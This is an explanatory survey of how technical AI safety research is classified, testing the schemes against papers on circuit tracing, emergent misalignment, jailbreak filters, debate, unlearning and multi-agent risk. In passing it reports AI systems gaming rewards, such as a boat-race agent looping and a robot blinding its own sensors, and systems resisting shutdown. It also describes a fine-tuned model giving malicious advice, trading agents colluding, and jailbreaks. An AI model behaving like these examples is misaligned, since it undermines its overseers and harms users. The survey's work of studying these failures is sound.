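# Classification schemes for technical AI safety research

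## What is being classified, and eight papers to test the schemes

Technical AI safety is research on methods, measurements and theory meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The term excludes law and policy work with the same aim. The research ranges from mathematical proofs to filters on commercial chatbots, and people disagree about its limits. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which counts AI safety papers, found no authoritative definition and wrote its own. It defines AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects, which includes work on biased credit scoring. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covers technical work against large unintended harms from future systems. Read strictly,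 the word "unintended" excludes defences against deliberate misuse, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon, yet Arb Research lists such a filter among the outputs of the AI company Anthropic.

A classification scheme is a set of categories and a rule for placing research in them. People build schemes for practical reasons. Arb Research wants its scheme to help newcomers see their options and find someone to talk to. Survey researchers need a list of categories to show respondents. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds), asked 272 experts about a set of risk categories. Funders use schemes to see where money goes and where it might be missing. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, while more than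 500 people work on the everyday correction of model behaviour inside companies. A donor could act on these figures, but they depend on how the scheme separates one kind of work from another.

### How a language model is made

Most current safety research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers begin by pretraining a network on an enormous body of text. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network learns grammar, facts and programming this way, along with any harmful material in the text.

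Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores reflect human preferences, often through a second model that predicts those preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers may also use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Once the model is deployed to users, its weights usually stay fixed, but the developer can still screen its inputs and outputs.

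The following terms describe kinds of safety research. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system by people or other models to find its weaknesses before hostile users do. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, often on a fixed set of tasks. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model while aiming to preserve the rest. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work humans cannot check directly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two different projects under this last term. One seeks a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the other seeks a mechanism that catches a finished model when it lies.

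### The eight papers

The following papers differ in method, aim and maturity. Several fit badly into any single box, which is why they make good test cases.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a language model with a more readable stand-in and used it to graph the steps behind a single answer. The stand-in is built from "features" that often match recognisable concepts. For the sum 36+59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the total, which combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. On prompts chosen to leave out the easy cases, the stand-in picks the same next token as the original model only about half the time. The method also does not explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another.

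GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure computer code gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with bad advice. A model they trained on wrong car-maintenance tips suggested robbing a bank to a user short of money. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, narrowed 2.1 million features to ten, and found that one, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also brought it almost back to normal. The finding also holds for models not made by OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026),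 in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in open-weight models and reached misalignment rates of up to 62%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for the inputs and outputs of a deployed chatbot. The filters are trained on examples that language models generate from plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a domain, and found none. That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version, evaluated with automated tests, blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the unfiltered model, and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the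 compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), adds a tool from interpretability research to the filter: probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity.

In an AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. A dishonest debater can cheat by splitting an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, the debater might claim that a large product of two primes is itself prime because it has no factor in this range, none in the next, and so on. Both sides can quickly test that the claim is false, but neither can find the factor. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol against this trick, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025)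 gave the proofs. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, an estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover earns reward only by showing in which direction a probability is off. An estimator that cannot find the flaw can slightly lower its probability for every subclaim, so that no single probability is wrong enough for the prover to earn much reward.

They proved that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. An honest prover can also win if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. True arguments that depend on finer margins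 lose under this protocol. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in existing ways of suppressing a model's dangerous skills. Reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages a model from using such a skill but leaves it in place, and ordinary unlearning is nearly as shallow, since a few steps of fine-tuning bring the skill back. The paper's method adds a step after unlearning, in which a new network learns to imitate the unlearned model's outputs and acquires the wanted skills without the unwanted ones. Much of the evidence comes from small models, including one that had to keep English and lose Korean and another that had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. A variant that uses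 less compute starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a new network. At its strongest setting, it matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute.

Google DeepMind published its study of cyberattacks as a summary by Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, and a full paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, identified seven typical patterns such as phishing, looked for the steps that demand the most resources from attackers, and built 50 test challenges around those steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, a score from early 2025 that is now only of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that evaluators had concentrated on breaking in and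 paid little attention to evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access afterwards).

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies what goes wrong when many AI agents interact. It has three failure modes: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, as when trading programs fix prices. Seven risk factors, including private information and runaway feedback between agents, can lead to these failures. Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent faithful to its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

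In *Logical Induction*, the oldest of the eight papers, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. They treated each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and required that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk could earn unlimited profit at those prices. They constructed an algorithm that meets this requirement. For instance, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, if the digits are too hard to predict. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper has nothing to do with language models, and ETO, which asks for a direct connection with the behaviour of deployed systems, would probably not count it as safety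 research.

### What a scheme sorts, and how it divides

Schemes differ first in what they sort. Emergent misalignment is a problem, comparing a model's features before and after training is a technique, and the paper by Wang and colleagues applies that technique to that problem. An agenda is a line of research with shared aims or methods that spans several papers and often several groups. Unlearning is one, and Arb Research's entry for it lists 18 outputs as well as people and funders. People and money are harder to sort than papers. For example, Alex Cloud, a co-author of the distillation paper, is listed under both unlearning and inoculation prompting, a method of asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training to prevent worse misbehaviour later. Adding up the names under each agenda would therefore count Cloud twice.

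A principle of division is the single question used to sort things into a set of categories. For example, "Does this safeguard change the model's weights?" separates unlearning from input filters. Hammond and colleagues in effect ask two questions in turn: whether the agents ought to cooperate and, if so, whether they share a goal.

Categories are exclusive if nothing belongs in two of them. The seven risk factors are presented as overlapping, since a feedback loop between agents may also be a security weakness. One expert in the Delphi study objected to multi-agent risk as a category on similar grounds, calling it "more a catalyst of other risks". Categories are exhaustive if everything has a place. A list of the stages of training a language model is not exhaustive for safety research, because *Logical Induction* belongs to none of them. Adding an "other" category would make the list exhaustive,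 but its contents need not have anything in common.

Granularity is how finely a scheme divides its subject. In early 2025, "AI and cyberattacks" looked well covered as a single category. When Rodriguez and colleagues divided an attack into phases, some phases turned out to have hardly any tests.

Four questions apply to every scheme: what it divides the research by, where it puts papers that are hard to place, what the division brings out, and what it hides. The paper by Wang and colleagues is hard to place because it is at once a study of a failure, a piece of interpretability and a repair.

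## Specification, robustness and assurance

Technical safety research can be divided by the kind of failure it aims to prevent. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed three such categories on the safety research blog of the AI company DeepMind: specification, robustness and assurance. Most of the scheme's parts came from earlier lists.

### Two earlier divisions

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote up topics from a conference on the future of AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. The section on making AI systems robust has four categories:

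- **Verification** is proof that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means that a system which meets its requirements has no unwanted effects. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** is protection against deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people.
- **Control** is the ability of people to correct a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

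The distinction between verification and validity follows from the form of a proof. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is flawless, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate the wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ with.

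Each category has a short-term and a long-term version. Short-term control includes handing a self-driving car back to a human driver. Long-term control includes the problem of systems that resist being switched off because they could not then finish their tasks. Under long-term validity, Russell and colleagues listed open problems in the theory of reasoning, including how to be uncertain about the logical consequences of one's beliefs. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016, addresses this problem and so fits an existing category in the 2015 scheme.

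Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, narrowed the subject to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They sorted five problems by "where in the process things went wrong", and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

- The designer may choose the wrong objective. The robot then causes side effects, such as knocking over a vase to save time, or hacks its reward, for example by disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess.
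- The designer may be able to judge good behaviour but only at a cost that rules out frequent checks. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective may be right and the learning may go wrong. The robot may explore unsafely, by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, or it may carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The second case is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

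If a system would still do harm after learning perfectly from unlimited data, the fault lies in its objective rather than its learning. Russell and colleagues had put both faults under validity, because a wrong requirement ψ and a false assumption φ about the environment can each make a verified system misbehave. Amodei and colleagues separated the two faults, and listed security, misuse and transparency (understanding what complicated systems are doing) as related problems outside their five main problems.

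### A rule for separating specification from robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) gives a definite rule for separating specification problems from robustness problems. In its test environments, a reinforcement learning agent moves one cell at a time through a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers want. A problem is one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are identical but the agent still does badly.

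The team trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each world. In the boat race, a specification problem, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps in an episode. R* measures net progress around the track. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow enters it every second step, so it earns about 150 points, loses 100 and ends with about 50. Sailing full laps earns no more than this. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth, which scores almost nothing on R*. More training would not have helped, because their visible reward was already as high as possible.

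Lava world is a robustness problem. The agent must cross a bridge over lava to a goal worth 50 points, again losing 1 point per step, and R and R* are the same. After training, the designers shift the bridge up or down by one cell. On the altered map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Leike and colleagues suggested that safety research should give specification higher priority than robustness. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so training it to perform well also encourages robustness, but the agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. The argument is sound for failures that an agent meets during training, but the agents in lava world met the moved bridge only afterwards, when it was too late to learn from it. Agents can also do damage while they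 learn. In another of the worlds, both algorithms learned to cross an island to a goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, and the imagined robot breaks each time it gets wet.

The rule also requires someone to have written R* down. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that outside a toy world, R* exists only implicitly, in what the designer wishes. They left out interpretability, formal verification, scalable oversight and multi-agent problems because these were harder to express as gridworlds. They also warned that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and recommended complementing tests with interpretability and formal verification, neither of which fits their definitions of specification or robustness.

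### The three categories of 2018

Ortega and Maini added assurance as a third category, which covers this work. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a statistical study of the literature, defines each category briefly. Specification is defining the system's purpose, robustness is designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling it during operation.

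*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the three levels of specification with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, credits the DeepMind blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed" and adds that the gap between them is not restricted to machine learning or even to software.

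*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the scheme to sort proposals from neuroscience. Its robustness category includes safe exploration and the handling of both adversarial inputs (designed to cause errors) and inputs unlike those in training. It also includes a system's knowledge of its own uncertainty, which helps the system fail gracefully when it cannot perform well.

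Assurance covers both understanding a system and keeping control of it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives one example of each: whether people can interpret the rule an agent follows, and whether they can easily and safely turn the agent off. Mineault and colleagues call the category "assurance (or oversight)" and include scalable oversight in it.

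The three levels of specification make it unclear which gap counts as a specification problem, a difficulty the gridworlds did not have. The gridworld rule compares the ideal specification with the design specification. Ecoffet and colleagues describe specification problems as a divergence between the intended goal and the resulting behaviour, which is the gap between the ideal and revealed specifications. Their definition also covers lava world, because the designers wanted the agent to cross the bridge and it ran at the lava. It makes every failure of behaviour a specification problem, so robustness is no longer a separate category. The two categories remain distinct only if specification problems are limited to errors in the written objective.

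Problems moved between categories as the schemes changed. The last column of this table follows how Juric, Ecoffet, Mineault and their colleagues applied the 2018 scheme.

| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a faulty reward | Validity | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Validity | Faulty learning | Robustness | Robustness |
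| Attacks on the system | Security | Outside the list | Robustness | Robustness |
| Switching a system off | Control | Mentioned under side effects | Specification | Assurance |
| Understanding its workings | No category of its own | Outside the list | Left out | Assurance |

The off-switch is the clearest case of a problem that moved to another category while the problem itself stayed the same. In the gridworlds it belonged to specification, because the visible reward gave an agent a reason to disable the switch. It was later placed under assurance, because the switch is a means of control. Both placements are reasonable, but the first is based on the cause of the failure and the second on the purpose of the remedy. Users of the scheme have also placed fairness in both categories. Juric and colleagues put it under specification, whereas Mineault and colleagues put detecting and correcting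 bias under assurance. A topic label such as "fairness" covers both deciding what counts as fair and checking whether a system is fair, which are different tasks.

### The scheme for policy readers

In 2021 a series of briefs from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, carried the scheme to people who make policy. In the overview, robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it easily, and specification means that its behaviour matches the designer's intentions. This last definition is the wide reading again. Assurance, on the other hand, became narrower. The definition does not mention control, and CSET's third brief, the one on assurance, is about interpretability. (The centre's later study of research clusters, Toner and Acharya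 (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning.)

The brief on specification uses products as examples instead of boats and lava. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of past hires. The company wanted the tool to give strong candidates high ratings, but the objective it set was to give high ratings to résumés like those of past hires. The tool copied the gender disparity in Amazon's hiring and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner argue that policymakers should worry less about the simple faults that engineers catch before release than about subtle ones that appear slowly or only at large scale. For any planned use, they recommend asking what objective the system has and what perverse behaviour that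 objective could encourage.

The division works well for this audience. A reader who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can still see that the Amazon tool's problem was the choice of target, and that testing it on more résumés of the same kind would not have fixed it. CSET also listed some topics it left out, such as how to integrate AI into existing networks and how to train the people who operate it.

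### Three papers that are hard to place

The study of emergent misalignment by Wang and colleagues could go under specification or robustness. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on code without noticing that the code is insecure. Training rewards the model for matching the examples, and the company wants secure code, so R and R* differ. This makes it a specification problem by the gridworld rule. But the model also gives malicious answers on other subjects, which the fine-tuning objective did not cover. It has generalized from insecure code to situations unlike the training examples, which looks much more like a failure of robustness.

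Later evidence complicates the choice. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so the erosion of that training cannot fully explain it. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the responsible features in a million web documents of the kind used for pretraining, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Rudner and Toner point out that predicting the next word of human text is only a proxy for giving sensible answers, and a model that predicts stories about villains well has to learn how villains talk. The fault may therefore lie in pretraining, which would make emergent misalignment a specification problem after all.

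The paper could also be classified under assurance, because the "toxic persona" feature distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones and could sometimes be detected before tests of the model's answers showed anything wrong. Specification is probably the best single label, since bad training data caused the misalignment and a small amount of good data reversed it. But that label doesn't cover the paper's main question of why a narrow fault spreads so widely. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, as Google DeepMind (2022) described, and researchers usually discuss that failure as a problem of inner alignment.

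*Circuit Tracing*, which graphs the steps behind a model's answer, is easier to classify. Mineault and colleagues treat interpretability as a form of assurance, and nothing in the paper strongly suggests another category. But the paper belongs in assurance more because of its aim than because of what its method can guarantee. Assurance is supposed to let people verify that a system works as intended, and the method cannot yet do this because it relies on a stand-in that often departs from the original model.

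*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* does not fit clearly under specification, robustness or assurance. One of the gridworlds includes a friend, who puts a reward where the agent is likely to look, and a foe, who does the opposite. Leike and colleagues count this as a robustness problem, which works when only one agent's success matters, but Hammond and colleagues are concerned with what happens to everyone. Two trading agents that fix prices together may each follow their owner's wishes exactly, cope with every market condition and pass every inspection. In that case, the harm comes from no fault under any of the three headings. Calling it a specification problem would require saying whose ideal specification the pair violates, and the three levels of specification assume a single designer with a single intention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),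 which reuses the vocabulary of specifying and verifying, includes settings with several stakeholders under specification.

### What the division brings out and what it hides

The scheme arranges safety research in the order of an engineering project. People decide what the system should do, build it to keep doing that under strain, and check and correct it in use. Separating these stages lets researchers ask whether one is delaying the others. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that specification is doing so. Work on interpretability, formal methods and evaluation does not combine into usable oversight, according to the essay, because translating human intent into something a machine can check has not matured into an engineering discipline. This argument would be hard to state in a scheme that did not treat specification as a separate task. The essay is partly advocacy, since it also presents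 a prototype meant to fill the gap.

The scheme also makes checking a separate category, which the 2016 and 2017 schemes did not. This matters because a repair succeeds if the system behaves better afterwards, while a check succeeds if it describes the system accurately, even when it reveals problems. Someone who judged *Circuit Tracing* by whether it made a model safer would undervalue it.

The largest omission from this scheme is misuse. If a criminal asks a model for working attack code and gets it, the model has done what its user wanted. If the developer forbids such help, the problem becomes one of specification, or of robustness if the criminal uses a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on chatbot filters, can therefore go under robustness. But it then shares a category with an agent that copes with a moved bridge, and the label doesn't show that the danger comes from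 the user. The Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks fits even less well. Its challenges measure how much a properly working model could help an attacker, so there may be no malfunction to classify. Rudner and Toner concede that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. A recent survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), lists specification and robustness problems as part of a "classical AI safety framing" that is mostly about accidents.

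The scheme also has no category for basic theory. *Logical Induction* describes no particular system whose purpose one could specify or whose behaviour one could check. The 2015 scheme had a place for it under long-term validity, but this one does not. Putting the paper in all three categories, on the argument that better theory would eventually help with each task, would not classify it. *Safety and Robustness*, an online guide that divides the field into seven groups, keeps a group for specification and adds a separate one for foundations. Mineault and colleagues similarly added a fourth label, "Simulation", for proposals to simulate the human brain in detail, because these would affect specification, robustness and assurance together.

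Ortega and Maini wanted a framework into which future posts on DeepMind's safety research blog would broadly fit, and they never said that it was complete. Announcing their post in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Vika Krakovna (2018) quoted their view that the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation" and their expectation that their views would "inevitably evolve". Given their aim, the lack of a category for misuse or for theory is a small defect.

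The reply is fair to Ortega and Maini, but it does not cover all the ways others used their categories. Juric and colleagues used the scheme to organise a count of research across the whole technical field. They searched three databases for nine technical topics, each labelled as specification, robustness or assurance, and charted the growth of each. They found that interpretability was the strongest source of growth. The nine topics did not include misuse or interaction between AI systems, so the charts could not show whether research on either was growing, shrinking or absent. The researchers said they were leaving better coverage of subfields to future work, but a reader who sees only the charts could easily mistake them for a picture of the whole field.

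## Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

Misuse and the world around an AI system do have a place in a scheme from 2021. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research in machine learning (ML) by what it does about hazards, meaning anything with the potential to cause harm. They sorted twelve problems into four categories:

- **Robustness** is withstanding hazards. A system should survive rare and extreme events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading programs wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. It should also survive deliberate attack.
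- **Monitoring** is identifying hazards. Its problems are detecting anomalies, including new kinds of misuse; getting models to state their knowledge and uncertainty accurately; and finding hidden functions, such as a backdoor planted by an attacker or a skill that nobody expected.
- **Alignment** is making the system itself less hazardous. Its five problems are learning human values that are hard to measure, acting on them, preventing a system from gaming a stand-in for the real goal, revising goals as ethical views develop, and avoiding unintended consequences.
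- **Systemic safety** is reducing hazards in the system's surroundings. Its two problems are using machine learning for cyberdefence and using it to help institutions make better decisions.

A footnote illustrates the idea with a wet floor. Drying the floor with a fan is systemic safety, and heeding a warning sign is monitoring. Robustness corresponds to young adults being less likely than the elderly to be hurt by a fall. The footnote has no wet-floor example of alignment, but a floor that never gets slippery would be one.

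Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the categories to a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs in the formula only indicate that the factors interact. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three, so it comes from a second principle of division, which is whether the danger lies in the model or in its surroundings. A program that watches for intruders on the computers running a model counts as monitoring under the formula but as systemic safety under the second principle.

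Hendrycks and colleagues first called the fourth category "external safety" and renamed it "systemic safety" in a later version of the paper. They probably chose the new name because it matches the vocabulary of hazard analysis. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a systemic hazard as one that comes from the wider social and technical system, including safety culture and management. This definition covers a careless safety culture inside an AI company, which it would be odd to call "external".

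### Problems for mainstream researchers

The list was meant to recruit researchers. In a commentary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks explained that the paper was written for ordinary machine-learning researchers, and that more than a third of them should eventually work on safety. He wanted to attract them with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hints at human extinction, with the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

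This purpose favoured problems on which researchers can measure progress. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed new benchmarks (standard tests with scores) for rare events, including extreme changes of conditions. They suggested testing detectors of hidden functions by planting known flaws in models, and testing forecasting systems on historical events using only data from before each event. They also rated every problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika later named measurable benchmarks as one sign that a problem is tractable.

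The 2021 paper gives less space to problems that were hard to measure. Interpretability has no separate heading because Hendrycks preferred narrower tasks, such as detecting unexpected functions. The paper mentions only briefly, under acting on values, that a trained system might pursue a different goal from its written objective. Hendrycks later co-wrote a forum post that moves this problem to a list of "possible additional areas", on the grounds that AI capabilities would have to advance before researchers could make progress on it. Tractability was a reasonable basis for choosing newcomers' projects in 2021, but it is a poor guide to how much the problem matters.

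The same post also moves honesty from monitoring to alignment, makes transparency a problem under monitoring, and adds cooperation between AI systems to systemic safety. Honesty could fit under either monitoring or alignment because an honest model's statements help people monitor it, and the model is also less dangerous in itself.

### The rule against raising general capability

A benchmark gives researchers something to compete on, but often the easiest way to raise a score is to build a more capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a rule that separates safety gains from gains in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and the ability to reason and plan. Suppose safety work on model A could produce either model B, which scores higher on a safety measure but has the same general capabilities, or model C, which scores higher on both. The rise in capability from A to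 C is a capabilities externality, a side effect of the safety work. B is clearly an improvement, but C may not be, because although a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, it can do more damage if someone misuses it or people lose control of it.

They ask researchers to report how any new method affects both the safety measure and some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Under the weak form of this rule, a method should improve the balance between safety and capability. Under the strict form, which they recommend to more cautious researchers, it should leave general capability roughly unchanged. A method that makes a model much safer and slightly more capable can pass the weak form and fail the strict one.

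The rule excludes parts of some familiar research topics. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty, and advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others. They are also wary of training on human preferences for everyday tasks, such as summarising text or writing code, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather have models learn lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge.

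Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. To researchers who argue that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers, they reply that many problems can be studied without such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. To teams who argue that their good motives justify racing ahead of competitors, they reply that a lasting lead is doubtful, and that the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. Others fear that safety work creates false confidence and speeds up deployment. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as a future danger, but thought it less pressing at the time, when many companies had no safety team.

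The strict form can also exclude worthwhile work, a problem these replies don't address. People don't trust unreliable AI with important jobs, so a method that makes a system dependable will often make it better at ordinary tasks too. Refusing such a method protects nobody if the gain in safety is large and the gain in capability is small. The weak form of the rule avoids this problem, but someone must decide how much added capability to accept for a given gain in safety.

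### Safetywashing: a test on benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. Its co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, both proponents of the rule. They use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The study calculated a capabilities score for each of 26 chat models from their results on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. It put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its position on this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The study then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation,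 which measures how closely two rankings agree. It reversed some safety scales so that a higher score always means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the models are in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% means that the safety order is reversed.

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table groups some of their results by the 2021 categories.

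| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Category | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | Alignment | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | Alignment | 78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | Alignment | −66.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Monitoring | 81.2% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | Monitoring | −86.0% |
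| ANLI | Correct inferences on questions that fooled older models | Robustness | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite typos and other distortions | Robustness | 65.5% |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | Robustness | −28.4% |

Some robustness benchmarks pass the rule and others fail it, so a funder who supports "robustness" could be paying for either kind of work. Scores on the older text tests rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. The distortions in AdvGLUE barely affect its correlation with capability, which is 61.7% for the undistorted tasks and almost the same for the distorted ones. Similarly, image models' accuracy on naturally confusing photographs has a correlation of 97.9% with their ordinary accuracy, but their resistance to small, calculated changes in an image has a correlation of −41.8%.

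Within monitoring, how closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy depends on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a second term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence is equally well calibrated, but its second term is only 0.0475, so it gets a much better Brier score purely because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

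These correlations compare different models, whereas a safety method usually changes one model. A method might make a given model more truthful without making it more capable, even though more capable models also tend to be more truthful. The high correlation for TruthfulQA therefore cannot show that such a method is useless. Ren and colleagues recognise the distinction, and note that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. They reply that researchers do not reliably keep to such comparisons. Early work on image robustness, for example, used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

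That answer supports better benchmarks, but not the broader conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research. MT-Bench measures whether people would like a chatbot's answers. Its high correlation shows that it is a poor test of whether a capable system has dangerous goals, but provides little evidence about research on such goals. The case against scalable oversight has a similar gap. It rests on two question-answering tests, one of which is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with a correlation of 77.7%. Oversight researchers use these questions to test whether a person can get reliable answers from a system that knows more, whereas the correlation is based on how well the system answers alone.

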